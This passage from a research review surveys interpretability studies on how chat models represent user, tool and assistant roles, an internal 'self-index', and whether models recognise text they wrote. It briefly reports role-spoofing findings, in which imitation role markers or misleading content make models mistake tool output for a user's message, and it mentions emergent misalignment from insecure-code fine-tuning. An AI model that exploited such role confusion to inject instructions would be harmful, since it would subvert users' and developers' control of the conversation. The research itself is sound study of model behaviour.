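Other experiments suggest that a text's style doesn't always determine which role a model assigns to it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, asked models whether the message containing a given snippet was a tool result, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". In one version, they combined several real messages into a single message, so that the content of the snippet suggested the wrong role. In another, they filled the messages with random web text and added imitation role markers made of ordinary characters.

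Gemini 3.6 Flash made mistakes with imitation markers but hardly ever with misleading content. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with imitation markers. These results show that models differ in which evidence they rely on, but they don't directly contradict the probe results, because they come from the models' answers to a question rather than their activations.

Edelman and colleagues also describe the original probes as an "inconsistent interpretability tool". They trained their own probes on whole artificial conversations instead of single messages, and these were better at detecting when a model had mistaken part of a tool result for a user's message. The probes worked best when the training conversations consisted of random tokens.

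Tags can also change what a model does with identical text. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then repeated the claim in a user message, a calculator tool's output or a memory block. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these roles made the model significantly more likely to point out the error. For gpt-oss-20b, the model in the gardening example, none of the increases was significant.

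Repeating the claim could itself draw attention to it, which makes the comparison with the original condition less reliable. Comparing the added copies with one another avoids this problem. Llama-3.3-70B rejected the wrong claim in 18 of 30 maths problems (60%) when the copy came from the user, but in only 1 of 30 (3%) when it came from the calculator. The claim had the same wording in both conditions, so the difference must come from whether it was presented as a user's message or a calculator's result.

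These findings can fit with those of Ye and colleagues. A short piece of arithmetic has little style, so the tag may be the best evidence of its source. A passage that begins "The user wants" has a very recognisable style, which may outweigh the tag.

### Comparing base and tuned models

All four models that Ye and colleagues probed had been through post-training, so their results can't show whether a model learns to recognise speakers by style during pretraining or only later.

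Some of a model's ability to distinguish roles probably comes from pretraining. Blevins and colleagues found that base models treat the two speakers differently when continuing a dialogue, and interviews and forums contain plenty of questions and answers. But a base model would recognize notes that begin "The user wants" as coming from a distinct kind of speaker only if its pretraining data included such reasoning.

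A small experiment by Edelman and colleagues shows how pretraining could produce a reliance on style. They trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations in which users, tools and assistants each use some tokens more often than others. To predict a reply well, the model has to distinguish replies to users from replies to tools. In pretraining, 90% of the conversations had no labels or boundaries. Instruction tuning then marked every message with special tokens, but the model still relied on the content, because content and tokens always agreed in this training.

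The researchers then added training examples in which a message had content typical of another role. The model began to follow the labels rather than the content, but it couldn't distinguish real markers from imitations. In this artificial setting, at least, the preference for content depended on the training data.

To test real models, researchers could train role probes on a base model and on its instruction-tuned version. A base model may never have seen the role tags, so *Small Vectors, Big Effects (2025)*, a study of reasoning, used the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" for Llama-3.1-8B. Both versions could read such labels, so researchers could compare them on the same neutral passages with the same labels. They would then test the probes on real conversations, both without labels and with the labels swapped.

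Success on the neutral passages alone would be little evidence that a probe measures roles, because almost any two labels will leave some trace in the activations. Training other probes on arbitrary labels such as "Red:" and "Blue:" would be a useful control. If those probes separated users from assistants just as well in unlabelled conversations, the original result would not depend on the meaning of the roles.

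If the base model's "User:" and "Assistant:" probes also worked on unlabelled conversations, and the control probes did not, the model probably learned to represent these roles during pretraining. If only the tuned model's probes worked, it more likely learned them during post-training. OLMo 2 would suit this test because it has checkpoints from each stage, and Pythia would help rule out the influence of chatbot transcripts.

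Ye and colleagues trained the probe to predict a tag, so even a clear result would be about roles in a text. They describe a high reasoning score as a sign that the model takes the words for its own reasoning, but the probe was not trained to detect that.

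## Whether chat models mark their own messages internally

Role probes treat the assistant's role as one label among several, but a chat model normally writes only in that role and so might represent it differently from the others. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference, which they call a self-index, and examined whether models use it to recognise their own messages.

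They compare these two abilities with ones found in animals. A singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, and a few species, such as chimpanzees and magpies, reportedly recognise themselves in a mirror.

### One text in three roles

The researchers wrote 150 short descriptions, such as one of the entries on a page of a ledger. The descriptions don't use the first or second person, name a role or give an instruction. Using each model's own chat template, the researchers made three versions of each description, as an Assistant message, a User message and a System message. They followed all three with the same user message, containing a question or a neutral request. Since the wording was identical, any difference in how a model represented the description had to come from the role or from the formatting the template adds for that role.

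In the main test, the text is the first message in the conversation. An Assistant message normally replies to an earlier one, so the researchers also tested 17 models with a user's request before the text.

They used half of the texts for fitting and the other half for testing. The 75 test texts have only 15 different wordings, each used with five sets of numbers. Models from Chinese developers got the texts in Chinese and the others got them in English, so some differences between models could be due to language.

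### The distance ratio

At each layer, Li and colleagues measured the distance $D$ between a model's activations for the same text in two roles. With A for Assistant, U for User and S for System, the ratio for the assistant's role is

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

Suppose the User and System versions are 2 apart and the Assistant version is 8 from each of them. Then $R_A = 2/8 = 0.25$, and the ratio for either User or System is $8/5 = 1.6$. If all three distances were equal, every ratio would be 1.

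A layer carries the self-index if $R_A$ is the smallest of the three ratios for at least 80% of the test texts. The researchers checked this both on the text itself and at the last token before the model's answer, and a layer had to meet the threshold in only one of the two places. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of the network carries it.

$R_A$ is the smallest ratio whenever $D_{US}$ is the shortest distance, so the criterion only tests whether the assistant's role is consistently the odd one out. Distances of 7.9, 8 and 8 would pass as easily as 2, 8 and 8. One of the three roles will almost always be the odd one out, and if chance decided which, it would be the assistant's in about eight of 25 models. The number of models with a self-index is therefore less informative than whether the index correlates with anything else.

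A model can distinguish the roles without a self-index. For example, if all three distances were 8, no version would stand out from the other two, but a probe could easily tell the three apart.

### Recognition in 25 chat models

Of the 25 chat models, 13 had a self-index. The researchers also asked each model "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered three answers: "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system. Qwen3.8-27B, a model from Alibaba, answered in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning first. It gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an Assistant message and at most 0.07 when it was in another role's message.

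Li and colleagues counted a model as recognising its own messages if the rate of "you" was at least 0.10 higher for Assistant messages than for either of the other roles. Seven models qualified. The table shows their rates after reasoning, except for the MiMo model, which answered without reasoning.

| Model | "You" for Assistant messages | Highest rate for another role |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.97 | 0.00 |
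| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The last three models gave another answer more than half the time, so "recognise" overstates their performance. EXAONE identified only about one in six Assistant messages as its own.

All seven models had a self-index. If recognition and the index were unrelated, the probability of this would be

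$$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} = \frac{1716}{480{,}700} \approx 0.004$$

This calculation treats the models as independent, but two of the seven are gpt-oss models and two belong to the Qwen3.8 series. The result is also much weaker for the conversations that began with a user's request. Five of 17 models recognised their own messages there, and all five had a self-index, but so did eight of the other 12. The same formula gives about 0.21 for these conversations.

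The results also depend on the cut-offs. Moonlight-16B-A3B had no self-index, but its probability of "you" averaged 0.66 for Assistant messages and at most 0.59 for other roles, and it was higher for the Assistant version in 136 of the 150 texts. This consistency suggests that the role had some effect on its answer, although the gap of 0.07 was too small to count as recognition. Moonlight would have a self-index if the criterion required 70% of texts instead of 80%, so it may be a borderline case for both the self-index and recognition.

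The six remaining models had a self-index but didn't recognise their own messages. In GLM-4.6V-Flash, the activations for the assistant's role were distinct from those for other roles at every layer, yet when the model answered in a single pass, it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for Assistant messages and 0.54 for messages from another role.

### Effects on next-token predictions

The self-index could be a harmless trace that the model never uses. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the model's next-token predictions on the text in each role. For a small difference $\delta$ between two last-layer activations, the divergence between the predictions is approximately

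$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. Doubling $\delta$ quadruples the divergence. If the predictions are about equally sensitive to all the differences between roles, the Assistant version should therefore diverge from the others by about $1/R_A^2$ times as much as they diverge from each other. For $R_A = 0.25$, that is 16 times as much.

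The measured ratios had a rank correlation of 0.94 with this prediction across the 25 models. They rose with a power of 1.57 rather than the predicted 2, though the uncertainty range includes 2. Some relation was likely because a model computes its next-token predictions from its last-layer activations. But those predictions generally also depended on the particular direction that sets the assistant's role apart, which wasn't guaranteed.

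In the seven models that recognised their own messages, the Assistant version diverged from the others a median of 5.1 times as much as the User and System versions diverged from each other. The median ratio was 1.3 for models with only a self-index and 0.46 for the rest.

The researchers also tested whether the difference between roles fades over the course of a message. For comparison, they changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". In Qwen3.8-27B, the last third of the text kept 39% of the difference made by such a word, 50% of the difference between User and System, and 99% of the difference between Assistant and the other roles. This model seems to carry information about the assistant's role through the whole message. The typical effect was smaller, with a median advantage of 14 percentage points for the assistant's role over the other two,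 even among models that recognised their messages.

### Replacing eight directions per layer

To test whether recognition depends on the self-index, Li and colleagues edited the activations of six models, one of them both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the Assistant and User versions of the fitting texts differed most. (One model has four parallel streams of activations, and there they used eight for each stream.)

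They then replaced a model's values along these directions with the values from the other version of the same text. If $x$ is the activation being changed, $y$ is the corresponding activation from the other version and the columns of $B$ are the directions, the edit is

$$x \leftarrow x + (yB - xB)B^\top$$

"Removal" gives an Assistant message the User values, and "installation" gives a User message the Assistant values. For example, an Assistant message might have a value of 5 along a single direction where the User version has 1. Removal changes the 5 to 1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

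The table shows how much of the original gap in "you" answers each edit closed. A figure of 100% means the edited message got "you" answers at the same rate as a message in the other role.

| Model | "You" before editing, Assistant / User | Removal | Installation | Removal, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, single pass | 0.80 / 0.04 | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after reasoning | 0.97 / 0.00 | 99% | 71% | 3% |
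| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 / 0.00 | 99% | 60% | −6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.99 / 0.00 | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 0.41 / 0.09 | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 0.24 / 0.05 | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.38 / 0.00 | 100% | 9% | −2% |

Removal worked in every model, but installation worked much better in some models than in others. In Qwen3.8-27B, installation raised the single-pass rate of "you" for a User message from 0.04 to about 0.53. In GLM-5.3-Flash, it raised the rate by only about 0.03.

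The random directions are a control, because any edit might confuse a model. They had little effect in the four strongest cases and in GLM, but closed a noticeable part of the gap in MiMo and EXAONE, where the gap was already small. The models also still answered at least 93% of simple questions about the message and about multiplication correctly, so the edits didn't damage them in general.

Removal worked even though Li and colleagues replaced only eight directions at each layer and left the role tag unedited. Replacing every difference between the two versions would necessarily make the answers the same, because the versions differ only in role and formatting. With the smaller edit, a model could still have attended to the tag when it answered and said "you". It didn't, so the answer must depend mainly on information that has spread from the tag to later tokens. In the Qwen and gpt-oss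 models, the edits worked best on the template tokens that end the message.

### The number game

A model might use these directions only to answer questions about who wrote something. Li and colleagues therefore tested them in a game that doesn't involve such questions. The system message explains that a "setter" thinks of a number and a "guesser" tries to find it. After an opening line from the user, the next message is something like "I'm the setter for this game." The user then says that it is the model's turn.

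If the announcement is in an Assistant message, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it is in a User message, the user is the setter and the model should guess a number. The wording is the same in both cases, so the right move depends on whom "I" refers to under Kaplan's rule.

The researchers edited a model only if it played correctly in eight trial games and answered a simple control question. MiMo and EXAONE failed because they nearly always acted as the setter, even when the user had claimed that role. The other models acted as the setter in every trial game with an Assistant announcement and in none with a User announcement. The table shows how the edits changed the share of games in which a model acted as the setter. The second system prompt added one sentence instructing the model to answer questions that weren't moves in the game.

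| Model | Removal, first / second prompt | Installation, first / second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, single pass | 0 / 0 points | +5 / +25 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after reasoning | −41 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 | +56 / +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | – / −100 | – / +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 | +52 / +66 |

No edit moved a model the wrong way, and random directions changed the share by at most 2 points. The clearest case is gpt-oss-120b, which stopped acting as the setter altogether after removal.

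But five of the 18 edits had no effect, and results from the game don't always match those from the direct question. In a single pass, removal eliminated Qwen3.8-27B's claim to have written the message, but the model still played the setter every time. Installation hardly made GLM-5.3-Flash claim a User message, but in more than half of the games it made the model act on the user's "I" as if it referred to the assistant. Li and colleagues conclude that more than one process uses the self-index. The mismatches suggest that these processes also use other information, or use the eight directions in different ways.

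The game is closer to Perry's test than a question about authorship is, because it tests for a change in what a model does. But the model could choose its move by reading the conversation as a script. If the assistant has said that it has a number ready, "Go ahead" is the assistant's natural next line. A person writing the script would choose that line too, without believing that she was the assistant.

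### The empty reasoning block

An Assistant message can differ from the same text in another role by more than its role tag. Some templates begin an earlier Assistant message with a reasoning block, which is empty if the model wrote no reasoning. All seven models that recognised their own messages have templates that add this block or some other tag before the assistant's text, as do three of the six models that had only a self-index.

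Qwen3.8-27B's template has an option to omit the empty block. In a single pass, omitting it reduced the probability of "you" for Assistant messages from 0.79 to 0.10. The assistant's role was then distinct at only nine of the 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network, so the model no longer had a self-index by the researchers' criterion. Much of what looked like a mark for the assistant's role was apparently a response to the block.

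The block is only part of the explanation. When Qwen3.8-27B could reason first, it kept its self-index without the block and answered "you" for 63% of Assistant messages. When the researchers prevented all later tokens in the gpt-oss models from using the extra formatting, the rate of "you" fell from 77% to 61% in the smaller model and only from 97% to 94% in the larger one.

Li and colleagues offer two further arguments against the formatting explanation. One is that installation makes a model claim a User message, which has no such formatting. This is weak evidence because the installed values come from an Assistant message that has the formatting. If the eight directions contain a trace of the reasoning block, installation copies that trace into the User message.

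Phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B had a self-index even though their templates add nothing to Assistant messages. This shows that a self-index can develop without extra formatting, but neither model recognised its messages. The best example of recognition without extra formatting is Gemma-4-31B. It failed in the main test, but when the conversation began with a user's request, it had a self-index and recognised its messages in a single pass.

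### What counts as the model's own message

People wrote all the texts in this experiment, and the researchers placed them in the assistant's role. A model's "own" text here therefore means text in the Assistant message, so the correct answer to the authorship question was "you" even though the model had written nothing. Recognising text that a model actually generated is a separate ability. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models only partly detect text that someone else has inserted into their turns.

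This also limits the comparison with crickets. The cricket's nervous system produces the suppressing signal when the animal sings, so the signal marks sounds the cricket made. The self-index marks any text the software puts after the assistant's tag, whether or not the model wrote it.

The objection to Oğuz and colleagues' sentences about "you" also applies to the authorship question. Its first option, "You (the AI assistant)", specifies which participant "you" refers to. A model could answer correctly by matching the word "assistant" to the role tag, without identifying itself as the assistant.

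Surprisingly, most of the models failed this easy question, perhaps partly because a description of a ledger at the start of a conversation looks like something a user pasted in. Gemma succeeded when a request came before the description, which fits this explanation because the description then looked like a reply.

### Base models and reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell whether post-training creates the self-index. They conjecture that it forms when training rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from outside material, as in reinforcement learning for agents that use tools. Their evidence is that Qwen3.8-27B has a self-index, while Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B, which have the same architecture, don't.

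However, the templates of the two older models don't add the empty reasoning block, and without it Qwen3.8-27B also lost its self-index in a single pass. The models still differed after reasoning, when Qwen3.8-27B claimed most Assistant messages as its own even without the block and Qwen3.6-27B claimed none. But the newer model's training could differ in many ways.

Reinforcement learning in general doesn't seem to be enough to produce a self-index. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct models had none, although their post-training ends with reinforcement learning. That training used automatically checkable tasks, so this result doesn't count against the narrower conjecture about agents.

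A related measure changed earlier in post-training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared how uncertain models are about the next token when they read their own text and when they read text from other models. The base version of OLMo 3 32B showed essentially no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, but before any reinforcement learning, the model was less uncertain about its own text only in the assistant's role.

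The self-index might also appear at that stage, but the two measures could develop separately because the self-index doesn't depend on who generated the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey also point out that post-training usually trains only the assistant's words. That alone could distinguish the assistant's role from the others, since a model would learn to write in that role and only to read the others. Li and colleagues reject a similar explanation because the twelve models without a self-index also had chat training. Such training therefore isn't always enough to produce a self-index, but it could still be the cause in the other thirteen models.

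Measuring $R_A$ doesn't require a model to answer anything, so researchers could easily add it to a comparison of role probes in base and tuned models. As a control, they could compute the same ratio for three characters in a play. If one character's lines stood apart just as strongly, then one role standing apart from the others wouldn't be evidence of a self.

### Neutral text and recognisable style

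Li and colleagues found that role tags can control a model's answers, but Ye and colleagues found that style usually outweighs tags. Both groups tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, so the choice of models alone can't explain the disagreement.

The difference comes from the style of the text. A description of a ledger doesn't sound much like an assistant, a user or a system prompt, so its style does little to counteract the tag and formatting. When reasoning was placed inside user tags, its style conflicted with the tag. Ye and colleagues describe tags as "weak offsets" to the effect of style, but a weak offset can still determine the answer when the style doesn't suggest a different role.

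The two groups also measure different things. A role probe shows which role's tags a text most resembles, while the self-index shows whether the assistant's role is distinct from two others. A model could therefore do well on one and badly on the other. Ye and colleagues also controlled for the reasoning block when they trained their probes, whereas Li and colleagues used unmodified templates for their main measurements.

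Researchers could combine the two experiments by putting text with a recognisable style into the wrong role. For instance, they could put a real user's question about growing tomatoes in an Assistant message and ask gpt-oss-20b who wrote it. If style changed the eight directions that Li and colleagues edited, the model should become less likely to answer "you", much as it did when they removed those directions. If the answer changed but those directions stayed the same, the model would be judging style in some other way.

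## Whether models recognise text they wrote

Li and colleagues tested models on text written by people. To test whether a model recognises its own text, researchers have to keep the role tag from revealing who wrote it. They usually put the text in a user message, mixed with text by other authors, and ask the model which text it wrote.

### Llama 3 8B before and after post-training

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The models summarised news articles and Wikipedia passages, or continued the opening of a text from a source such as Reddit. In one test, a model was given two versions side by side and had to choose the one it had written. In a harder test, it was given a single text, along with the original article and instructions, and had to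 answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it had written the text.

In the harder test, a model counted as right if it gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human's. A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 20% after its own text and 15% after the human's would count as right, although it would usually deny writing either.

| Texts | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| CNN summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
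| BBC summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia summaries | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations | 65.8% | 48.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the tuned model did significantly better than that on everything except Wikipedia. The base model never did.

Part of the tuned model's early success came from using length to pick out its own texts, which were mostly longer than the human ones. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from a human's in the side-by-side test, but it largely lost the ability to tell its text from other chat models' text. It may therefore have been detecting a style that chat models share.

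The researchers also checked whether the model was just picking whichever text was more predictable to it. On the continuations, that strategy would have been right in 99% of pairs. But the model's answers barely correlated with predictability. The researchers conclude that the tuned model learned about its own style during post-training, but knowledge of how chatbots in general write would explain its scores against human text equally well.

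### A vector for claiming authorship

To see how the tuned model classifies texts, Ackerman and Panickssery took 290 pairs that it had classified correctly and subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own. They then removed components linked to particular answer words, such as "Yes" and "Me". Adding the resulting vector at around layer 16, in the middle of the network, made the model label every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model label none as its own. Removing the vector's direction altogether lowered the share of texts it labelled as its own from about 50% to under 30%, so the model normally relies partly on that direction.

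The vector also worked when the researchers added it only to the text being judged, not to the answer. It activates most on cheerful, supportive texts and least on rude or technical ones. It therefore partly detects the kind of prose that post-training encourages.

The vector contains other things as well. With it added, the model chose "I am" over "Someone else is" when asked who Optimus Prime is. Strong steering in the opposite direction made the model choose V as the Roman numeral for one, which suggests that the vector still partly represented the written word "I".

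The vector was more active on model-written text than on human text in the base model too. But its activity was related to the answer only in the tuned model, with correlations just a little above 0.1.

### Claiming the librarian's text and denying the pirate's

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) tested the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on text it had written in character. The 22 characters included a librarian, a professor, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. The system prompt for each was "You are" followed by the character. In each role, the model summarised 30 news articles in one sentence each. G. then showed it the summaries and measured the probability that it would answer "Me" instead of "Someone else".

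The table shows the results when the model judged the summaries without a character of its own.

| Author of the text | Probability of "Me" |
|---|---|
| The model as the default assistant | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| The model's base version | Similarly high |
| The model as a librarian | 0.89 |
| The model as a pirate | 0.05 |
| A human | Near zero |

In a separate set of 20 summaries by the model and 20 by people, it was right 90% of the time, far better than the 8-billion-parameter model.

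Whether the other answers are right depends on what "you" refers to. If it means the trained network, the model is wrong about the pirate, because the same network wrote those summaries, and wrong about its base version, because that has different weights. If "you" means the Assistant character, the model is right to say it didn't write the pirate's text.

G. therefore calls the ability "Assistant-recognition", reasoning that if the model has a self at all, it is the character that post-training mainly shapes. Even this name may overstate the ability. The librarian and the base model aren't the default assistant, but their one-sentence summaries presumably read like something it would write. The model seems to be detecting whether the Assistant could have written a text.

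### Comparing a text with what the Assistant would write

For the default assistant, G. could predict the answers from how uncertain the model was about each next token as it read a summary. If $H_e(\text{text}_g)$ is the average uncertainty of the model in role $e$ when it reads text by character $g$, the gap for a character $p$ is

$$\Delta H_p = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_p) - H_p(\text{text}_p)$$

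The Assistant was less likely to claim it had written a character's text when this gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters. Low uncertainty alone isn't enough to make the model claim a text, since it can predict the Declaration of Independence very confidently but doesn't claim to have written it.

The obvious extension to other roles would compare the reader's uncertainty with the author's. This worked for readers like the professor, who are close to the Assistant, but failed for distinctive ones like the pirate. A comparison with the Assistant worked better for those:

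$$\Delta H_A(g; e) = H_{\text{Asst}}(\text{text}_g) - H_e(\text{text}_g)$$

Here is an example with invented figures for a model playing the pirate.

| Summary by | Uncertainty as Assistant | Uncertainty as pirate | Uncertainty as the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Librarian | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The pirate predicts the dragon's text and the librarian's text worse than their authors do, by 0.3 in each case, so comparing the pirate with each text's author would not distinguish the two texts. But the pirate predicts the dragon's text better than the Assistant does, by 0.6, and the librarian's text worse. If the pirate judged authorship only by whether a text was more like its own writing than the Assistant's, it would claim the dragon's text. In the experiment, the pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's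 with a probability of only 0.30.

G. also tried each of the 22 characters as the point of comparison in place of the Assistant. The Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 candidates for seven of the eight most distinctive readers, but between 15th and 22nd for readers close to the Assistant. The pattern is therefore real but moderate. Predictions from a rule based on it had a correlation of 0.47 with the answers of characters left out of the fitting.

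G. proposes that the model performs a likelihood-ratio test, comparing how probable the text is for its current character with how probable it is for the Assistant. On this account, the Assistant is the only alternative available because the model represents every character as a shift away from it. However, G. calculates those shifts by subtracting the Assistant's activations from each character's, and subtracting the pirate's instead would make every character a shift away from the pirate. Measuring shifts from the Assistant therefore can't show that the Assistant is special, though the comparison of 23 candidates is some evidence that it is.

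G. also steered the model along a direction related to its uncertainty. At full strength, steering could raise the probability of "Me" to 0.99 or lower it to 0.05, both for the model's own summaries and for human ones. The effect came mostly from steering the tokens before the summary. This may have changed how likely the model was to answer "Me" for any text, which wouldn't show how it tells one author from another. G. presents the likelihood-ratio account as speculation and says the circuit remains unidentified.

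### Recognising text while writing it

A model could also recognise that it is the one writing. The evidence that base models can't do this comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey, whose test doesn't involve asking models who wrote a text. Five tuned models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each was least uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers. This effect was absent in models with around two billion parameters and largest in those with around 70 billion.

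The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such advantage, but it was tested on the tuned version's answers rather than its own. The comparison of OLMo 3 checkpoints is fairer because each checkpoint was tested on text it had generated itself, and the advantage again appeared only with post-training. Preference optimisation then extended it beyond the assistant's turn to text in the user's turn and text without a template.

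Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked the tuned Llama whether someone else had begun its answer. For example, they had a user ask it to think of a food, then started its reply with "Haggis is". The model usually reported the insertion. The researchers then replaced its stored activations for the user's message with those from a request to describe haggis. In four of the five topics they tested, this lowered the probability that the model would report an insertion to below 0.01. The replacement worked even after the answer was complete, so the model must have compared the answer with the request when it was reporting.

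The researchers interpret the stored activations as the model's intention. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests that models might recognise their own output by checking it against an earlier intention. But the replacement also changes what the user seems to have asked for, so the model may just be judging how well the answer fits the request, as an answer about haggis fits a question about haggis. The researchers tried this only on a tuned model, so the contrast with base models rests on the uncertainty measurements.

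### Tuned models that don't recognise their text

Post-training doesn't reliably enable models to report whether they wrote a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reviews earlier experiments with mixed results, including work by Davidson and colleagues in which models chose answers by their apparent quality, regardless of who had written them.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten tuned models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judge 1,000 short texts and 1,000 longer ones. Each model had written a tenth of each set. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1% of the time for short texts and 72.3% for longer ones, but they would have scored 90% by always answering "no". When asked to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10.9% and 10.3% of the time, about as often as by guessing. For the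 longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though those families had written 40% of the texts.

Telling the models which ten systems might have written the texts made little difference. Nine of the ten could also name their own family when asked who they were, so an inability to name it doesn't explain the failure. But some could not identify themselves by their exact name. GPT-5 rejected "gpt-5" as an unreleased model, which would stop it from choosing itself even if it recognised the style.

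These results conflict less with Ackerman and Panickssery's than they seem to. Bai and colleagues scored only the models' answers, not their confidence, so a model that nearly always said "no" got no credit for being slightly less sure of that answer when the text was its own. All the comparison texts also came from other AI models, and Llama 3 8B could hardly distinguish such texts from its own once their lengths matched.

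A model's activations can also contain a difference that its answers don't reflect. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, found that three tuned models of about eight billion parameters were right only 39% to 49% of the time when judging whether they had written a single text. The researchers then used each model's final-layer activations to classify the texts by author, and pushed its output towards the classifier's answer. Accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%.

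The information was therefore present, but a classifier that separates two sets of texts doesn't show that the model recognises one set as its own. A researcher could probably train a similar classifier to separate Dickens from Shakespeare. In this method, the classifier predicts who wrote the text, and the edit makes the model output that prediction.

A model can identify itself correctly yet fail to recognise text it wrote. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which can make a model malicious in general. The model still usually identified itself correctly when asked who it was, but it could no longer pick out its own summaries much better than chance.

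### Which name the "I" takes

A model's name can come from a single sentence in the prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word in a list of good and bad words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favoured their own names. GPT-4o's preference disappeared when it was used through its programming interface, which doesn't add the website's system prompt.

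They suspected that GPT-4o couldn't correctly identify itself without that prompt. When they asked, "Which version of Claude are you?", it answered that it was Claude 2.0. This is weak evidence, because the question presupposes that the model is Claude. In a stronger test, they added one line telling a model, truly or falsely, which model it was. The table shows how often the model's choices favoured its true name.

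| Model and rival | Told nothing | Told its true name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 53% | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 51% | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | – | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | – | 90% | 12% |

The preference followed the assigned name, and fully reversed in three of the four cases. Words such as "me" and "mine" mostly followed the assigned name too. Under its true name, GPT-4o paired these words with "GPT", and words such as "they" with the rival's name, at least 98% of the time. When told that it was Claude, it did so 0.1% of the time. The preference also appeared when the models were told that they were "Kingo", an AI that Lehr and colleagues invented.

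They considered whether merely mentioning a name might make a model favour it, but the line "You are not ChatGPT" often increased the preference for the other name. They also told the models to be neutral and unbiased, reasoning that a model only playing a part would then play a neutral one. Gemini's preference did not change. This doesn't rule out role play, because a character called Gemini can still favour itself when told to be fair, as people do.

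One would also expect these results from a model that tracks reference within a text. The prompt includes the line "You are Kingo", so by Kaplan's rule the addressee's "I" refers to Kingo, and many speakers in the training text think well of themselves. All the models tested had been post-trained. If a base model also favoured Kingo when given a transcript that opens with the same line, pretraining alone would be enough to produce the effect.

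Without the prompt line that identifies it, GPT-4o is in a position like Perry's in the supermarket. It has plenty of information about GPT models but doesn't apply it to itself. The line supplies the missing identification, but a false line works just as well, so the model identifies itself by whatever name the prompt provides.

### Why base models fail

A base model may have little to recognise. The best possible test for telling its text from human text uses the ratio

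$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{human}}(x)}$$

which is positive when the model is more likely than a human writer to produce the text $x$. Pretraining pushes $p_\theta$ towards $p_{\text{human}}$. If the two became equal, the ratio would be zero for every text, and nobody could tell the model's writing from a human's. Post-training gives a model a style of its own, and with it something to recognise.

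Lack of information can't be the whole explanation, though. Llama 3 8B's base version could barely distinguish the tuned version's text from human text, if at all, even though the tuned version does have a distinctive style. Yet the authorship vector showed that the base version's activations differed between the two kinds of text.

The base model might instead have failed to understand the question. Ackerman and Panickssery report no control task that would show whether it could answer other questions in the same format. But there is some evidence that its answers depended on the texts. Before the researchers trimmed the news summaries, the base model's own were longer than the human ones, yet it was more likely to attribute longer summaries to someone else.

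That mistake fits the third explanation, that nothing in pretraining links "you" to the model's own output. In web text, the "you" in "Did you write this?" is almost always a person, so a base model may pick out the text that a person would have written. The pretraining data also contains no examples of the model's own output labelled as its own.

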